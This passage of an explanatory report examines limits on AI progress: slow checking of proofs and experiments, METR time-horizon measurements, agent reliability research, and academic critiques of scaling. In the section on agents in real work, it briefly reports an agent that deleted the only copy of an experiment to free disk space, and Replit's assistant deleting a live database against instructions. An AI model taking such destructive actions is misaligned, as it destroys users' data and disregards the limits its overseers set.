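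Mathematicians have checked results much more slowly than the model has produced them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof (summarised in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). He expects mathematicians to need time before they accept the results. Some papers are almost unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

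So in mathematics, slow human checking hasn't stopped models from improving, but it has delayed when other people can rely on their output. The manuscripts are also tentative evidence that skill carries over to work without an exact check. If Sutherland is right about the manuscripts that haven't been formalised, which are the majority, the model can write valid research proofs that no program has verified. But OpenAI hasn't released the model, and outsiders can't tell how much of its training used Lean or model judges, so writing these proofs may be close to what it was trained to do.

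### Experiments that take months

In much of science, the only conclusive check is an experiment. A crop trial takes a growing season, and a drug trial often takes years. Waiting for such results is impractical in reinforcement learning because each training step depends on the one before, so the delays add up. If every step of the 450-step run described in the previous section had to wait six months for its rewards, the run would take 225 years, and more laboratories wouldn't shorten it. Wei thinks AI has advanced so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

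Developers can still train models to predict the outcomes of experiments that someone has already done, and checking a prediction against the known result takes a second. Thousands of completed trials could supply Wei's answer key. The main risk is that the results are already in the model's training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. To avoid this, developers would need unpublished experiments or ones that finished after pretraining, and there are far fewer of those.

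Simulations and quick laboratory tests are another substitute. They accept many wrong answers, but that matters less when a model uses them to choose what to test next. Suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 works, and a simulation passes every drug that works and 1% of those that don't. Only 9% of the drugs it passes will work, so a pass doesn't prove that a drug works. But a laboratory that tests only the drugs that pass will need about 11 trials per success instead of 1,000.

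Each of the 11 trials still takes as long as before. Better models could therefore greatly speed up experimental science and still not match the pace of mathematics in 2026, when a result took a few hours and a computer could check many of the proofs. This supports the case for slower progress in such fields more than the case for a ceiling, and the rate would depend partly on how many experiments people and machines can run at once.

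## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer, 2025 to 2026

Even a task that is easy to check can be too long for an agent to finish. The reliability argument is that every extra hour of work gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake, so agents will either be limited to short tasks or need constant supervision. Much of the evidence comes from METR, which compares how often models complete tasks with how long the same tasks take people.

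### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it should complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Length means the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself take ten minutes over a two-hour task. METR estimates the horizon in four steps:

1. It assembles tasks that a program can score. The original suite had 170, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and they took people between one second and 16 hours.
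2. Skilled people do the tasks while METR records their times. For tasks without a recorded time, METR estimates one.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
4. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

P(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, had similar figures, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

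*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. The dataset was too small to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves every time the task grows by a fixed amount, T, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element:

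P(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

This is the continuous version of LeCun's (1 − e)^n. It implies that an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it must succeed on both days. If T is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate, s, is T × ln s/ln 0.5.

| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if T is 5 hours | Delay if horizons double every 7 months |
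|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 97 minutes | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 46 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 4 minutes | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 26 seconds | 5.5 years |

The last column shows how much later the stricter horizon would reach a given task length than the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 3.3 doublings to this delay, or nearly two years at this rate.

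Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one constant instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant risk of failure would predict. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk, it would halve with every additional hour and a half and reach 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting mistakes, but Ord pointed out that combining results from people of different ability would also produce a slower decline.

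### Claude Opus 4.5 and the mixture of tasks

METR later measured Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite and got a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. A curve of METR's form that passes through both measured points has a β of about 0.58, and it declines much more gradually than Ord's:

| Task length in human time | Success predicted by the half-life model | Success on METR's form of curve |
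|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The model did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant risk of failure implies. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' risk of failure probably isn't constant. Based on fits by the blogger Fergus Hamilton, he concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

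But the same pattern can appear even if the risk of failure never falls during any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on the 60% of tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the other 40%.

| Task length | Success on suitable tasks | Success on unsuitable tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% |

Together, these two kinds of task reproduce Opus 4.5's horizons almost exactly. The unsuitable tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and by five hours nearly all the successes come from the suitable tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

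In this example, the 80% horizon is almost six hours for suitable tasks and ten minutes for unsuitable ones, but 28 minutes for the two combined. A user who can tell the two kinds apart can therefore safely delegate much longer suitable tasks than the combined figure suggests.

### What repeated runs show

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the fitted curve can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. If β is below 1, the same curve could come from tasks in which that risk is constant, falls or rises. Running each task more than once gives more information.

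If an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a similar two-hour task succeeds. If the risk rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so both one-hour attempts should succeed more often than the single two-hour attempt. If the risk falls, they should both succeed less often.

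Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For all five leading models in the original suite, runs from different batches pointed to a rising risk. In METR's newer suite of 228 tasks, the results also pointed to a rising risk for three of the five testable models, but this evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

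The test assumes that runs of the same task are otherwise independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao couldn't verify either assumption, and credits AI assistants with much of the derivation and code. Even if the result holds, it could be because mistakes accumulate during a task or because a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same task at several lengths.

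The repeated runs show that failures concentrate on particular tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that when a model repeated a task, its runs all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. An older customer-service test shows the same pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of the test's tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 2% of the time.

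Retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. A second success is also more likely after a first.

### Horizons longer than the test

METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the newer suite, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. METR has since estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one and said they were not robust.

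The tasks also differ from most jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the tasks involved software or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. Programs score the results, agents rarely face tight limits on resources, and nobody else is working on the same thing. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled more in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to seek out information.

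The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for models better in some fields than in others. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks estimated to take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They scored the share of each task that a model completed, weighted by importance. In software engineering, the score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A long document task may repeat an easy operation many times, while a long programming task usually has more parts that must work together.

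### Small error rates and a million-step puzzle

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan and all the information they needed. The models only had to look up numbers in a table and keep a running total. On tasks like this, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete, so for the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate only has to halve in that time.

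Accuracy per step did not stay constant, though. When Sinha and colleagues put more mistakes into a model's record of its earlier steps, the model made more mistakes in later steps. Larger models had the same problem, but training models to reason before answering largely fixed it.

Splitting up the work can also prevent mistakes from spreading. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER asked a model afresh, showing it only the current position and the information needed to choose the next move. It collected answers until one led the others by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote goes wrong with probability:

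1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If each move has a 99% chance of being correct, a flawless solution is practically impossible without voting. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the risk of error to about one in a million per move, which gives about a one-in-three chance of a flawless solution. A four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%.

MAKER shows that errors per token or per step don't set a fixed limit on how long a task a model can complete, but its puzzle is unusually well suited to the method. A known procedure gives the right move in every position, and a short description of the position contains everything the model needs. A programmer, by contrast, has to discover the steps while working, and an early decision may be wrong for reasons that only appear hours later.

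Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and usually makes the same mistake, waiting for a three-vote lead reduces its accuracy to 23%. METR's repeated runs suggest that this is a serious limitation, since models often fail every attempt at a task. Voting is harder to apply to long programs, because two programs can both be right without being identical, so a system can't just count matching answers.

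### Whether agents recover

Recovering from mistakes matters more for an agent than for a model writing a single answer, because an agent can see the results of its actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first step that took each run off course. Among runs with such a mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

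A step was also about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if it followed a wrong step. Some of this probably reflects differences between tasks, because an agent that doesn't understand a task will make many wrong steps in a row even if none of them causes the next.

At the same overall error rate, an agent whose errors cluster completes more runs without any errors, though each error makes another more likely. If an agent errs on 3% of steps after a correct one and on 36% after a wrong one, about 4.5% of its steps are wrong in the long run. If errors at that rate were independent, 25% of 30-step runs would be free of them. Clustering raises this to 40%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

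How often agents recovered from mistakes depended on the environment. Programming agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests exposed them. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong but lacked the feedback to fix it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The mistakes typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. Claude did the annotation, so these percentages depend on its judgement. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover from mistakes.

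One remedy is to let an agent go back to a point before its mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved the agent's working memory and files at every step, so that it could return to an earlier state with a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents that could go back did better than agents that carried on, restarted from the beginning or had another model review each action. The agents that carried on stopped improving earliest.

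By contrast, Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failures. In most of the others, the cause was a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's note about the failed attempt is meant to keep the agent from repeating the mistake, and in its tests agents also learned which requirement they had failed. Neither method can undo a payment or a sent email.

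Another way to catch mistakes is to train a separate model to look for them. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and none found it in more than a third of the programming or computer-use runs. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on annotated runs, did better. Using it to choose among several attempts raised an agent's success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

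### Whether better models are enough

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) that larger base models won't be enough for agents to handle long tasks, and argue that agents need better methods for planning and memory. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks, then collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, made up a larger share of all failures.

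Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it only shows which failures dominate in models from one period. Testing whether better models eliminate those failures would require several generations of models. METR's series covers more generations, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. That assessment is based partly on a small sample of failed runs, but if it is right, new models have been reducing the weaknesses assumed to be permanent in the reliability argument.

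"Better model" may also cover improvements in reinforcement learning, which previous sections distinguish from pretraining. An agent's success also depends on the software around the model, which controls what stays in the model's input, how tools work and when to retry. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists among its open problems how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from this software, and whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

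Adding software to a model doesn't always improve its performance on long tasks. When Khanal and colleagues gave ten models an additional memory for such tasks, none of them scored higher. An agent can't easily benefit from stored notes if it saves the wrong information or doesn't consult them when they're relevant.

### Reliability as a separate measure

A success rate doesn't reveal whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably on all of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures in four groups:

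- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost about the same.
- **Robustness** covers whether an agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability** covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- **Safety** covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

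Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They call this an "industry-wide plateau" because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar scores.

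Recent models' confidence matched their success rate better and they broke fewer rules, improvements that the average hides. However, they were still inconsistent between runs, and on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

The way the overall score is built also limits how much it can rise. Most models already did well at coping with failing tools and changed formats, and these two measures make up two ninths of the score. Consistency of outcome is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed:

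| Successful runs out of 5 | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues designed their consistency measure to be independent of ability, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. If a new model completes each of the same tasks four times out of five, the score drops to 0.36, although almost everyone would prefer the new model. A flat score therefore means that users still can't count on getting the same result twice, even if agents fail less often than before.

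They anticipate the objection that sufficiently capable models will automatically be reliable. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but reply that agents are far from perfect and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. Two agents with 90% accuracy can be very different to work with. If one always fails on refunds, a company can assign refunds to a person, but if the other fails on a random tenth of requests, someone has to check every request.

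### Agents in real work

Benchmarks usually record only whether an agent completed a task, not what else it did. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark counted the run as a success. Rabanser and colleagues cite similar failures outside the laboratory, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

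In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's own research, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The share would be higher if it included failed tasks.

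The apparent conflict with METR's horizons of 12 hours and more may come partly from differences in the tasks. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while researchers often discover what they want by looking at partial results, so some interventions may have been changes of direction rather than rescues. OpenAI may also count hours differently from METR. OpenAI's figure still suggests that a benchmark horizon overstates how long an agent can usefully work alone.

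An unreliable agent can save time if someone checks its work. Suppose that checking takes a share r of the time needed to do the task, and that a person redoes every failed task from the beginning. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the human time per task, as a share of the original, is:

r + (1 − p)

If checking an agent's work takes 20% as long as doing the task by hand (r = 20%), an agent that succeeds half the time cuts human work to 70% of what it was, and one that succeeds 99% of the time cuts it to 21%. Improvement beyond that saves little more work until people can stop checking. These figures assume that people catch every failure, which is doubtful because checks are imperfect. The calculation also helps to explain why coding assistants spread before they were reliable, while an agent that issues refunds without supervision must be much more reliable.

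### A ceiling or a lag

If reliability only lagged behind capability, the 80% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time) would trail the 50% horizon by a roughly constant amount of time. Kwa and colleagues' original results fit this pattern. Their 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which, with a doubling time of 207 days, puts the 80% horizon about 14 to 18 months behind.

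The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. Between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the best-known time-horizon figures for Anthropic's models rose almost fivefold at 50% success, from 59 to 289 minutes, but less than doubled at 80%, from 15 to 27 minutes. Two models are too few to establish a trend, especially with such wide margins of error, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

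Nobody has good measurements of how long a task agents can complete at the success rates that unsupervised work often requires. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time) of about four minutes, while the type of curve METR fits implies about seven seconds. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 3.6 years under the half-life model and 6.6 years under METR's curve. For a company deciding whether to remove human supervision, a delay that long could have much the same effect as a plateau.

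For software tasks with clear feedback, the evidence fits a lag better than a ceiling. Successive models have completed longer tasks at both success rates, and checkpoints, voting and trained checkers can each remove some of the remaining failures. There are far fewer measurements for tasks where agents get little feedback, and the limit there could be either a long lag or a ceiling. If the 80% horizon stopped growing over several generations of models while developers were still trying to raise it, that would be evidence for a ceiling.

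## The academic case for new architectures, 2025 to 2026

Many AI researchers doubt that better versions of today's models, however reliable, will ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn as well as people can. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

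### What the survey measured

AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI question, that would be roughly 150 to 260 people, and chance alone would give a margin of error of five to seven points. Self-selection could matter more, since people with strong views on AGI were probably more likely to answer.

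Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun. Live Science described the question as being about language models, but it asked about "current AI approaches", which is broader. It's unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models among these approaches, which were new when AAAI was preparing the report. The survey shows that many academics thought scaling was not enough, but it doesn't show that they expected a plateau. Someone who expected AGI within five years, after one more breakthrough, could have answered "very unlikely".

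AAAI also asked how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, that is, work with explicit rules and facts, as a logic solver does. Almost 62% of respondents said at least half. AAAI was founded in 1979, when most AI research was symbolic, so its members may favour symbolic methods more than researchers at AI companies do.

Later evidence of expert opinion concerns other questions. A survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI, which they could want without expecting progress to slow by itself.

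According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a 12-person panel that assessed AI for Stanford University in November 2026 thought that scaling was running short of good new data and that computation for leading models cost too much. It expected scaling to give way to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time. But according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the panel also wrote that the next five years would be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continued. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, had also served on the AAAI panel, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

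### Chollet and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks most tests measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a developer can buy almost any skill with enough training data, so skill at a task shows little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks of:

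(skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems become equally good at a game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Language models learn from an enormous amount of experience, which counts against them by this measure. Chollet considered the industry's focus on such models a damaging detour. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his claim that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years.

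Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little. For years, the test worked as Chollet intended. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite a huge increase in pretraining. Then the o3 preview scored 75.7%, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025, and leading models initially scored in single digits. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%.

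ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal and plan, and the score depends on how few actions it uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

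| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. On games it solved at the same reasoning setting with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, but it lost points with the Standard harness because it had to keep reconstructing what it had already learned.

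OpenAI had noticed the same problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. So a low score can reflect a lack of working memory in the surrounding software, even when it looks like a limit of the model. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

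ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. However, the human players remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter is closer to their conditions in that respect.

The efficiency result is the most damaging to Chollet's argument. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

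That covers only the experience a player gains during a game. Chollet's denominator also includes everything before the game, and a developer can train a model on thousands of similar games even if the test games are secret. People bring years of experience to the test too, but far less of it consists of text or puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. This caveat is reasonable, and ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But researchers can no longer cite these games as something language models can't learn efficiently.

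### Marcus and generalisation beyond the training data

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well between their training examples but badly beyond them. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the network learned to always output 0 as the last digit and failed on odd numbers. A person would notice that the rule is to copy. Marcus thinks AI needs symbolic parts that can represent such a rule with a variable, as in "output = input", which works for any number.

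Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* makes the historical case for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, and notes that LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio once hoped neural networks would replace symbols entirely. In an October 2025 lecture reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus said that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law, and that he had been hearing promises for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the problem.

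He draws on experiments with more recent models. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems that combine many simple operations. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. After training on many multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed almost completely on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations they had seen in training. For example, the models often got the last digit of the product right, which depends only on the last digits of the two factors.

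These models answered with little or no written reasoning, and few people could multiply such numbers reliably without paper. A current model can also write a line of code that multiplies numbers of any length. The errors may come from noise, as Raju and Netrapalli argue, rather than from a failure to learn the procedure.

Apple researchers extended the argument to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models on four puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi, that could be made harder by increasing their size. Reasoning models had no advantage over ordinary ones on easy versions and did better on medium versions, but both failed completely on hard versions. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models used fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution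 procedure didn't help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude. He objected that the longest Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the models' output limit, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a program to solve large Hanoi puzzles. Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged mistakes in it, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

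The output limit explains only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs (4,095 moves), but the models were already failing at ten. A small error rate explains more. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve five discs (31 moves) 86% of the time, but ten discs (1,023 moves) less than 1% of the time. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the general rule. The voting system described in the previous section later solved 20 discs.

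Apple's river-crossing results are better evidence for Marcus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Hanoi puzzle with five discs but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Accumulated errors can't easily explain that failure. The researchers suggested that the web contains many worked Hanoi solutions and few for that river crossing. But the river crossing may be harder because it requires search, while Hanoi can be solved with a known procedure.

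### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which pass information through once, in one direction. He thinks such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so they need vast amounts of data and still represent those concepts incompletely.

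Theorists have proved a related limit for the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a transformer can compute only functions in the class TC⁰ if it must answer immediately and stores its numbers with limited precision. TC⁰ consists of the functions that can be computed by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on.

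Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times, and the model must say where each cup ended up. The effect of each shuffle depends on those before it. A circuit can save time by combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, but this takes about log₂ n rounds. If a model has a fixed number of layers, a long enough sequence will need more rounds than it can perform. Most theorists believe that no method can solve the problem in a fixed number of rounds, though nobody has proved it.

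Written reasoning removes the limit, because the model can note the order of the cups after each shuffle and read it back before the next. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the written steps add, under mild assumptions about the model's design:

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more |
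| Proportional to n | The cup problem, and any other process with a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row covers almost everything people normally consider practical to compute, so no known theorem rules out human-level reasoning by a transformer that can write as much as the task requires.

The limit on immediate answers is also less severe than it sounds. If each round of combining takes two layers, 60 layers are enough for 30 rounds, or about a billion shuffles. Real models fail on much shorter sequences because training hasn't produced the right parameters, and the theorems don't cover which parameters training will produce. For the same reason, they don't answer Russell's complaint about data, because a model that can represent a concept in principle may still need far too many examples to learn it.

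Russell's example is that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by surrounding its stones in a way it didn't recognise as dangerous. This is strong evidence that a network can have gaps that a person wouldn't. But the program already combined a neural network with tree search, a classic symbolic method, and still had the gap, which counts against Marcus's remedy as well as against plain networks.

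### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, criticise the source of the training data more than the network's design. They argue that a system trained on human text mostly learns what people already know. They want agents that act over months or years, observe the results and receive rewards from their environment. A health agent, for example, would learn from changes in a user's sleep and heart rate rather than from a person's judgement of whether its advice sounds good.

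In a podcast interview that September, Sutton went further and called language models a dead end. He said they predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and have no goal that would make one action better than another.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero learned Go without human games and surpassed every program that had used them. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a research agenda, treats it as an open question whether pretraining on human data confines AI to human concepts.

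AlphaProof was built from a pretrained language model, so it also shows that learning from experience may not require abandoning language models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is already a limited form of learning from experience. A model that has learned to make a program pass its tests is predicting more than what people would say. Extending this to the health agent is difficult because its rewards arrive slowly and depend on many things besides its advice.

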